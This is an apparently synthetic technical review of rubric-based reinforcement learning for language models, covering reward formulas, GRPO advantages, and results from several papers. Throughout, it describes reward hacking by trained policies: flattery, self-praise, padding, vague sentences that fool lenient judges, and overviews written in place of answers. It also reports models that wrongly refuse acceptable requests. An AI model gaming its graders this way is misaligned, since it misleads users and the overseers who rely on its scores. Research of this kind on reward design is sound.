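# Rubric-based reinforcement learning for language models and the choice of training queries

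## How a checklist of criteria becomes a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks whose answers no program can check, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay. A second language model grades each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written for one request. The grades add up to a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The method spread quickly from 2025 on, and most research has focused on better rubrics and graders. Researchers have studied the requests much less, although the requests determine what the model practises and, to a fair extent, what a rubric can usefully test.

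### Training a model on its own responses

Developers first train the model to predict text and then, usually, to imitate example answers. The second step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and researchers usually measure later gains against the model it produces, the SFT baseline. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next and doesn't need example answers. The model receives a query (most papers say "prompt") and writes several responses. Each response gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, each response it samples is a rollout, and the score is the reward.

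*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, contrasts RL for language models with classical RL. One of its classical examples is a thermostat that switches a heater on and off. Each switch changes the room's temperature, and the thermostat's next action responds to the new temperature. In the standard set-up for language models, the model takes one action per query, the whole response, and gets one reward for it. The next query comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on that response. Developers therefore choose the query distribution, which is the set of training queries together with how often and in what order each one appears.

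### Where the score comes from

The cleanest source of reward is a program that checks the response. Lambert gives two examples. If the query asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code extract the final number from the response and compare it with 77. If the query asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, a test script runs the function on 0, 1 and 10 and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, though some set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and according to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), it has driven the recent progress of reasoning models.

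*Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's overview of the field, attributes much of this success to the fixed rule, which is harder for a policy to exploit than a neural network's output. Developers can therefore train for longer and on more data before the run goes wrong. But this only works when such a rule exists. A parent who asks what to do about a child's fever could get a hundred good answers with hardly a sentence in common, so there is no string to match them against. A good answer has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe, and some answers will be better on one count and worse on another.

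For open-ended requests, developers long relied on learned reward models. People look at two responses to the same query and pick the better one, and a model learns from many such pairs to give each response a score. The standard assumption ties the scores to the choices by a formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points about 88%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is RL against this kind of reward model. It works on any task where people can say which of two responses they prefer, which includes nearly all tasks.

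Human preference labels are expensive. Lambert puts a single human comparison at a dollar or more in 2026, and a comparison by a language model at under a cent. A preference label also combines every difference between two responses into one judgment. If annotators tend to pick the more complete answer, and complete answers tend to be long, the reward model may well learn to reward length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the superficial features that such models overfit to. Developers also can't make a preference model count safety three times as much as tone without collecting new preferences.

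A simpler method replaces human comparisons with a strong language model that rates each response from 1 to 10. Wolfe reports that such judges agree with people fairly often, but that they favour long responses and their own output, bunch their scores in one part of the scale, and grade poorly on queries they could not answer themselves. A single question about overall quality does little to limit these biases. A rubric replaces it with several narrower questions.

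### From a rubric to a number

The word "rubric" comes from education, where a rubric helps different teachers give the same essay the same mark. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric for language models by four properties: its criteria are explicit, they have an organised structure, they divide into independent units, and a grader can verify each unit separately. Lambert reprints a ten-item rubric for a query in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One item requires exactly five artifacts, which anybody can count. Another requires "informative and engaging language", which leaves the judge to give something close to an overall opinion. Rubrics vary a lot in how much they leave to the judge.

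In the common form the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and each criterion carries a weight. A positive weight marks something the response should contain or do, and a negative weight marks something it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as follows, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the response and 0 if not:

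$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The reward is the total absolute weight of the desired criteria that the response meets and the undesired criteria that it avoids, divided by the total absolute weight of all the criteria. It always lies between 0 and 1.

Take an invented rubric for the parent's query about a feverish five-year-old. The response should name warning signs that call for urgent care (weight 3), advise plenty of fluids (weight 2) and ask how long the fever has lasted (weight 1). It should not recommend aspirin, which is dangerous for children (weight −2). The weights without their signs add up to 8. Suppose the policy writes four responses and the judge grades them like this:

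| Response | Warning signs (+3) | Fluids (+2) | Asks duration (+1) | Recommends aspirin (−2) | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 0.75 |
| B | no | no | yes | no | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.375 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8 | 1.0 |
| D | no | yes | no | yes | 2 | 0.25 |

Response D recommends aspirin and still earns 0.25, because the advice about fluids happens to carry the same weight as the aspirin penalty. A blank response would also earn 0.25, because it avoids aspirin. Whoever sets the weights decides how much meeting one criterion makes up for failing another, even if they haven't thought about each trade-off.

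Other versions of the formula differ less than they appear to. Gunjal and colleagues phrase their pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so every weight is positive and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses no weights, and its reward is the share of items satisfied, minus a penalty for breaking the required format. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form as a weighted sum without the division. Gunjal and colleagues divide so that rewards stay comparable between a query with seven criteria and one with twenty. They also point out that RLVR is the special case of a single criterion with weight 1, where an exact check replaces the judge.

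### From a number to an update

A reward of 0.75 doesn't tell the training algorithm much by itself. On an easy query it may be the worst response the policy ever writes, and on a hard one the best. Older algorithms deal with this by training a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, and most experiments with rubrics use it. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same query and takes their average reward as the expectation. The gap between a rollout's reward and that average is its advantage. In the version that *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out, GRPO also divides the gap by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are:

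$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The four fever responses have a mean reward of 2.375 / 4, or about 0.594. Without the division, their advantages are +0.156 for A, −0.219 for B, +0.406 for C and −0.344 for D. The update then raises the probability of every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) in A and C and lowers it for B and D, in proportion to the advantage. It does not distinguish the sentences in C that earned points from the rest. Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and a penalty, the KL term, discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. Lambert notes that many recent reasoning runs leave out the KL term.

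Only differences within the group count, so adding the same amount to every rollout's reward doesn't change the advantages. For example, giving two points for avoiding aspirin produces the same advantages as subtracting two for recommending it, as long as the divisor stays at 8.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in score. Suppose three responses to the fever query score 0.625 and a fourth scores 0.75 because it also asks how long the fever has lasted. Before the division, the advantages are about −0.03 for the three and +0.09 for the fourth. Afterwards they are −0.58 and +1.73, the same as if three responses had scored 0 and the fourth 1. A one-point difference therefore affects the policy as much as a difference of the whole rubric would, even if it results from a mistake by the judge. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division because of a related problem,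 its bias towards queries on which the rewards barely differ. Lambert notes, however, that the division also strengthens the signal on hard queries where only one or two rollouts succeed, and the policy may have the most to learn from those.

If all four responses score 0.75, the mean is 0.75 and every advantage is zero. With the division, the formula would give zero over zero. *OR Else* (2026) shows the usual fix, which is to add a small positive constant to the denominator, but the advantages are still zero, so the reward doesn't change the policy. A KL term, if the run has one, can still change it, but that term carries no information about quality. In RLVR, this happens whenever the policy always solves a query or never does. Rubrics make exact ties less common, since the four fever criteria allow nine different rewards, while a pass-or-fail check allows two. But every response may still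 meet every criterion on an easy query, or fail the same criteria on a badly built one.

Responses can earn the same reward without being alike. Response A earned 0.75 by leaving out the fluids. A response that covers all three desired points and then recommends aspirin also earns 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, or 0.75. If a group held only these two kinds of response, GRPO would favor neither, although the difference would matter to a parent. How much a model can learn from a query depends on the spread of its rewards, which is separate from their average.

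### What the designer can change

All of this serves one objective. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, a paper on designing queries and rubrics together, describe it as the expected reward over queries $q$ drawn from a distribution $Q$ and responses $y$ drawn from the policy $\pi_\theta$. In symbols:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)} \big[ R(q, y) \big]$$

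The formula averages the grades that the policy's answers receive over many queries drawn from the query distribution $Q$. Training adjusts only $\theta$, the policy's internal parameters. The designer chooses everything else, namely $Q$ and the rubric and judge that together make up $R$. Zhang and colleagues observe that existing rubric methods work on the rubric and the judge but treat $Q$ as fixed.

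Yet $Q$ determines how much each kind of query counts toward the objective. If nine draws in ten are questions about fever and the tenth is about contract law, a gain of 0.1 on fever raises the objective nine times as much as the same gain on contracts, so training will improve the policy more on fever. The choices of queries, rubrics and judge also depend on one another. Each new query needs its own rubric, and a judge that grades fever advice well may grade contract advice poorly.

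Changing $Q$ changes what $J$ measures, so training rewards from runs with different queries are not directly comparable. A run on easy queries may show a higher training reward than a run on hard ones and still produce the worse model. Comparing query choices therefore requires a test that all the runs share, ideally one with a different judge.

### When the reward and the quality part ways

Even in a single run with fixed queries, a rising reward is weak evidence of a better model, because the model may be reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising the training reward without the improvement in quality that the reward was meant to measure. This includes cases where quality stays the same, which narrower definitions exclude. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* requires the true objective to fall while the reward rises, and Mahmoud and colleagues similarly require the policy to move away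 from the intended target.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people or algorithms aim at it. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward may score just as well on new queries, because the wrong behavior it learned carries over to them.

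Models can hack exact checks too. Lambert's Fibonacci tests cover only three inputs, so a function that just stores the three answers would pass. The usual forms of hacking change when a judge replaces the program. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking in RLVR mostly means gaming explicit rules, while policies trained on rubrics come to rely on flattery, praise of their own answers and length.

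Sources differ in emphasis on how far a good rubric protects against this. Wolfe expects detailed criteria to make the judge more reliable and so lower the risk. Mahmoud and colleagues accept that rubrics are easier to interpret and control than a single overall score, but insist that a rubric is still a stand-in for quality and can fail in two ways that need different fixes.

The first is judge error, where the judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet. Suppose response B adds the sentence "See a doctor if you notice anything worrying." It names no warning sign, but a lenient judge might credit the three-point criterion anyway. B's reward would then rise from 0.375 to 0.75 and its advantage from −0.219 to about +0.06, level with response A. Training would favour B's vague sentence as much as A's real list. Once every rollout contains such a sentence and the judge credits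 them all, the criterion adds three points to every score and no longer affects the advantages. The reward is higher, but the parent is no better informed. Denying credit that a response has earned also distorts training, but it does not reward the policy for criteria it has not met.

The second source is an incomplete rubric. If the rubric omits something important, a worse response can score higher even when the judge grades correctly. Suppose response C, which meets every criterion, also recommends an adult dose of a fever medicine. No criterion mentions doses, so the judge answers all four questions correctly and C keeps its reward of 1.0. Training then reinforces C more than any other response in the group, even though its advice could harm the child. A stronger judge would catch B's evasive sentence but would not change C's reward. Correcting that would take a better rubric, or a query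 narrow enough for a rubric to cover. If the parent had written "Tell me about children's health", the rubric's author could list a handful of facts and miss the rest, or fall back on a criterion such as "covers the main points" and leave the judge to guess what they are. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about broad queries.

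## Rubrics as Rewards: training on medical and science questions

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on queries much narrower than "Tell me about children's health". They trained a small model on medical and science questions that already had reference answers, and compared several ways of scoring its responses. *Rubrics as Rewards* first appeared in July 2025, and a revised version followed at ICLR 2026. The experiments compare rewards, but some of the results are also relevant to the choice of queries.

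### The queries and their rubrics

The 20,166 medical and 20,625 science queries come from public collections of questions for training reasoning models. About half of the medical queries concern diagnosis, and 2% concern medical ethics. The science queries are mostly about chemistry and physics, because Gunjal and colleagues matched them to GPQA-Diamond, one of their two tests.

An OpenAI model, either o3-mini or GPT-4o, read each query with a reference answer written by human experts or stronger models, then wrote the rubric. Its instructions allowed 7 to 20 criteria, but the average was about 7.5, so most rubrics must have been close to the minimum.

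Every criterion belongs to one of four categories. Essential criteria are facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid. Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness, optional ones cover style or extra depth, and pitfalls are common mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues gave the rubric writer an example with a query about stones in the ureter. One essential criterion is that the response identifies a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test, and an optional one is that it states "The final answer is (B)".

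That example is a multiple-choice question, which a program could have graded. The question from the parent with the feverish child doesn't come with answer choices. Every query also needed a reference answer, so the training set could only include questions that somebody had already answered.

### Adding up the criteria or giving one score

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. One of them, explicit aggregation, is the weighted sum from the fever example. In the first version of the paper, the weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.8 for an avoided pitfall.

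If a rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, the weights add up to 5.2. A response that fails one essential criterion and does everything else right earns 4.2 / 5.2, or about 0.81, even though the definition of "essential" makes it invalid.

With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the query, the response and the whole rubric, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can now give that response a 2. But nobody can tell from the rating which criterion lowered it, and the judge regains some of the discretion that a rubric is supposed to remove. The scale is also too coarse to separate every rollout, because Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per query and there are only ten possible ratings.

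### Results on HealthBench and GPQA

The policy was the version of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The main baseline was Likert scoring, in which the same judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In a stronger baseline, the judge also saw the reference answer. A third baseline used one generic rubric for every query, with criteria such as correctness and conciseness.

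HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, has 5,000 health queries and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, and a judge grades the responses against them. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science. The ICLR version gives relative gains over Likert scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The first version gave 28% on HealthBench-1k, a subset of 1,000 queries, and 13% on GPQA-Diamond. These are the scores from the first version, in percent:

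| Reward used in training | HealthBench-1k | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| None (Alibaba's instruction-tuned version) | 23.6 | 36.0 |
| Likert scoring | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Likert scoring with reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Generic rubric | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Explicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Explicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Implicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 |
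| Implicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 |

Implicit aggregation beat explicit aggregation on both tests, whichever model wrote the rubrics. But the main comparison with plain Likert scoring favors rubrics, because only the rubric writer was given the reference answer. When the Likert judge is given it too, the best rubric run leads by less than half a point on HealthBench-1k and by about one point on GPQA-Diamond, where the standard deviation over four runs was around four points. On these queries, most of the gain may well come from the reference answers rather than from splitting them into criteria.

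A second set of runs gives stronger evidence for rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 queries from HealthBench itself and tested on the 1,000-query subset. Likert scoring reached 23.9% without reference answers and 31.7% with them. Implicit rubrics reached 32.0% when written without reference answers and 35.9% when written with them, slightly more than the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. The comparison without reference answers is informative because those rubrics used no more outside information than plain Likert scoring and still scored eight points higher.

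The two sets of runs also allow a rough comparison of training queries. With either kind of Likert scoring, the 3,500 HealthBench queries gave about the same result as the 20,000 medical ones. With implicit rubrics by o3-mini, they gave a higher score, 35.9% against 31.1%. One plausible explanation is that a rubric for a realistic health query can include the safety advice and tone that HealthBench grades, while a rubric for an exam question mostly checks the diagnosis. But Gunjal and colleagues did not design the runs to test query choice, and the reference answers changed along with the queries, so this is only weak evidence that the queries made the difference.

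Training with a generic rubric gave a score of 29.0%, compared with 37.2% for the full query-specific rubric, so criteria need to fit the query. (The same full rubric scored 35.9% in the runs above, which gives some idea of the noise.) Leaving out the weights made little difference, and, puzzlingly, leaving out the pitfalls raised the score slightly, to 38.4%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make. The wording may also have contributed. Their published instructions have many pitfalls begin with "Does not mention", while the judge is told to reward responses that satisfy the rubric, so a judge that takes the wording literally would count a response as satisfying such a pitfall when it leaves the point out.

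Another weakness of the HealthBench scores is that GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and test responses. A policy that had learned to exploit its leniency would keep that advantage on the test. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has fixed answers, but the gains there are smaller. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, adds some evidence that rubric training carries over to such tests. Its rubrics come from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and the judge has access to source material that is not given to the policy. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved on GPQA-Diamond and three other reasoning benchmarks after this training.

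### Smaller judges

Grading 16 rollouts for every query is expensive, so it matters whether a cheap judge is good enough. Gunjal and colleagues took clinician-approved answers from HealthBench and had OpenAI's o3 model write a deliberately worse version of each. Judges of different sizes, from 3 billion parameters up, then rated both answers. The judges rated the better answer higher more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved the most.

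The results were less consistent when the judges supplied training rewards. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%. The 7-billion-parameter judge was the smallest, but with rubrics its policy scored higher than those trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge and a 32-billion-parameter judge (26.2%). Differences of a point or two here are probably noise.

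Spotting a deliberately damaged answer is also easier than grading a policy that has thousands of chances to find weaknesses in the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues later studied the harder task in the same two domains.

### RLVR as a rubric with one criterion

Gunjal and colleagues observe that RLVR amounts to a rubric with a single criterion, so the same training code can handle both closed problems and open questions. Chen and colleagues describe work that does this, with exact checks for the closed problems and rubrics for the open questions. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone.

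However, the comparison understates how much RLVR depends on its exact check. A language model grades every rubric criterion, so each added criterion is another chance for judge error. Adding up several criteria also allows trade-offs like the one with aspirin, which are impossible with a single criterion. Finally, the weighted sum does not cover implicit aggregation, the version that worked best, because there the judge weighs the criteria itself.

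### Earlier methods and their queries

Researchers trained language models against written rules before the field used the word "rubric". For the paper *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wrote 16 principles about harmless behavior. A model compared two responses to a query and picked the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, then used its score as the reward, so the principles affected the policy only through that learned score.

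RL used almost 1.3 million queries, and a language model wrote about 86% of them. Bai and colleagues used this same set in every RL run to compare the rewards fairly, so their results can't show what the queries contributed. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile queries.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards came closer to a modern rubric. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response contains a short apology or judges the user. A grader model estimated how likely each statement was to be true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary preference-based reward model. In a human evaluation, the model trained this way gave safe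 responses 97% of the time and wrongly refused about 3% of acceptable requests. A model trained on human safety ratings always responded safely but wrongly refused 15% of acceptable requests.

Mu and colleagues also varied the queries while keeping the reward fixed. They had about 6,700 safety-related queries, some of which the policy should refuse and some of which it should answer. Changing the ratio between the two kinds traded safety against needless refusals. The policy also handled requests about self-harm badly, where the right response is a sympathetic refusal. There was initially about one of these requests for every four queries the policy should answer. Adding more self-harm requests until the ratio was about one to one improved the style of those refusals without harming the other safety measures. The reward was partly preference-based and the subject was narrow, but this is direct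 evidence that the query distribution can change behavior under a fixed reward.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) came out in the same month as the first version of *Rubrics as Rewards*. It used 130,000 queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A larger model used responses of varying quality to each query to list the ways a response could fail, then turned the list into a weighted checklist. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses per query, and a judge scored both, with help from small programs for criteria that could be checked exactly.

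Training then used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better response in a fixed set of pairs, so the policy doesn't produce new rollouts during training. This training improved the model on all five benchmarks. For example, its score rose from 78.1% to 84.1% on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions. All the rewards compared used the same source of queries.

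Before training, Viswanathan and colleagues kept only the 40% of response pairs that differed most on at least one criterion, since the model learns little from nearly equal responses. This in effect selects queries by the spread of their response scores, although they did not test the filter separately. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, which they took as a sign of reward hacking. They added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

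### Rubrics for a model that uses tools

Rubrics can also grade a series of actions. In another Scale AI paper, *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 queries that require several calls to tools such as calendars, databases and email. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, judged each run, and the reward was the share of essential criteria that the run met. A run that meets three of five essential criteria scores 0.6, but would score zero under an all-or-nothing reward. Dumitru and colleagues estimate that more than 85% of runs did not fully solve their task, so an all-or-nothing reward would have left most groups of runs with identical scores and nothing to learn from.

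On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of such tasks, coverage of the rubric criteria rose from 23.5% to 30.4%, and the share of tasks scoring at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Dumitru and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to high-quality data that matches the task. They report no run with other queries or another reward, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from the data. Scale sells this kind of training data, and their post ends by inviting inquiries about the dataset.

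## Improving the rubric while the queries stay fixed

Gunjal and colleagues wrote each rubric before training and never changed it. Such a rubric may separate bad answers from decent ones but give every good answer the same score. Its author also has to guess what the policy will learn to do. Several later methods change the criteria, or how the judge applies them, but keep the training queries fixed.

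### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, a different team from the one behind *QUBRIC*, start with a mathematical question: where do errors in a reward do the most harm? Suppose training maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The ideal result multiplies the initial model's probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

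$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the query, $y$ a response and $\pi_0$ the initial model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor for a response with reward 0.9 is about 55 times the factor for one with reward 0.5. Training therefore concentrates probability on the responses with the highest reward, whether or not they are ranked correctly.

To work out the damage, Zhang and colleagues put each response on a scale of true quality from 0 to 1, where 0.9 means better than 90% of the initial model's responses. A function $f$ turns true quality into the reward used in training, so $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of a response whose reward is $u$. If $f$ changes only the order of the responses and not the spread of the rewards, the trained policy beats the initial model at this rate:

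$$W = \int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

The weight $w(u)$ reflects how often the trained policy writes responses with reward $u$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect reward gives a win rate of 90%. A reward that reverses the order of the worst half of responses gives 89.8%, so those errors hardly matter. A reward that reverses the order of the best half gives about 60%. With that reward, as the penalty weakens, the win rate peaks at about 63% near $\beta = 0.2$ and then falls toward 50%, although the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this form of reward hacking over-optimization.

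The formula assumes that the error depends only on how good a response is, so it doesn't cover the errors real judges make in response to content, such as crediting flattery in good and bad answers alike. Still, it gives a reason to worry about ties at the top of the scale, which rubrics produce easily.

One of the paper's medical examples has such a tie. The query describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc, and asks for the likely diagnosis. Two responses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identify a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes and call it an emergency. The initial rubric gives each 18 of 20 points, although only one says that the patient needs urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After a language model compares the responses and revises the rubric, they score 25 and 22 of 27 points, and most of the difference comes from a new criterion about imaging.

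The full method repeats this step. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the query alone. It then compares the two responses in a candidate pool that score highest on the rubric, and adds or rewrites criteria to tell them apart. The candidates come from stronger models, because the policy rarely writes excellent responses itself.

Stronger models' responses can mislead an ordinary preference-based reward model, because it may learn to reward their style. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on pairs of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of from the policy itself, the resulting policy's win rate on medical queries fell from 26.8% to 22.4%. A rubric should be less vulnerable, since it rewards only what its criteria cover.

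For the rubric experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and varied only the responses used to refine the rubrics. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most diverse pool came from 16 leading models. The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the policy, and all figures are percentages:

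| Rubric | Win rate, general queries | Win rate, medical queries | HealthBench | Win rate, finance queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL, imitation of great responses | 35.9 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| Written from the query alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 |
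| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 |

By win rate, RL with the unrefined rubrics did worse than plain imitation on the general and medical queries, but RL with refined rubrics did better. In longer runs, the policies trained on unrefined rubrics peaked early and then got worse. The most refined rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that disagreement between two models would not affect the comparison, but this meant that training pushed the policy toward the judge's own preferences. The HealthBench scores, which rose by a more modest five points, are better evidence because clinicians wrote the criteria.

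Their explanation also fits the data only in part. They checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong responses, counting ties as errors. Agreement rose from 40.3% for the unrefined rubrics to 49.2% for those refined with four great pairs, which supports the explanation. Agreement was slightly lower for the rubrics refined with diverse pairs, at 47.9%, yet training with those rubrics produced the better policy.

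### Adding criteria during training

Answers from stronger models can't reveal every habit that a policy will pick up. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore write new criteria while the policy trains. They give the example of a query about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds irrelevant chemistry still gets full marks. Another answer remarks that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and gets nothing extra for it, which they count as a missed strength. (In fact sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion rewarding that remark would teach the policy a mistake.)

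At each training step, both the current policy and a control model answer the query. The control is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each with one from the policy and one from the control, and turns differences that the rubric misses into new criteria with positive weights. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are merged. The judge grades the rollouts on the original rubric plus these additions, and GRPO updates the policy as usual.

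This could help with the response about the feverish child that met every criterion but recommended an adult dose of medicine. If the control model's answer doesn't recommend that dose, o3-mini may identify the difference and add a criterion about it. If both answers do, there is no difference to identify, and the instructions forbid o3-mini to add criteria from its own knowledge, so the rubric will probably still miss mistakes that both models make.

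Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can distort an update:

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The left side is the distance between $g_U$, the update that a complete rubric would give, and $g_R$, the update from the actual one. The right side contains $\|w_I\|_1$, the total weight of the missing criteria, and a square root that measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit on the error. The bound assumes that the judge grades correctly and that each new criterion belongs in the complete rubric, so it covers error from incomplete rubrics but not from the judge.

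The experiments used 1,500 general queries and 1,864 expert queries in science and mathematics, all with rubrics written by people. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the judge GPT-4.1-mini. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are tests in which a language model compares two answers to a general request. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The GPQA-Diamond scores come from training on the expert queries and the others from training on the general ones:

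| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Likert scoring | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Same, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
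| Same, plus online criteria (control: initial model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Same, plus online criteria (control: previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Online criteria beat human-written rubrics on every test here. The claimed gain of up to 8 percentage points comes from the ordinary AlpacaEval score, which rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. With length controlled, the same run gained only 2.4 points. The human-written rubrics had raised the ordinary score by 16 points without changing the length-controlled score, so most of the apparent progress on this test probably came from longer answers. The gains of two to four points on the other tests are more believable.

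Comparing two responses worked better than inspecting one. When o3-mini was given a single response from the initial model, training with the criteria it added lowered the GPQA-Diamond score below that of the untrained model. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that models are better at describing how two answers differ than at listing what one answer lacks.

The new criteria often required practical advice or reproducible steps. About 8% were meant to stop the policy from gaming the rubric, for example by penalizing needlessly long lists. A new criterion for one chemistry query required the answer to stay in one language. o3-mini's instructions included looking for language switching, which suggests the researchers had already seen policies do it.

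### Comparing responses one criterion at a time

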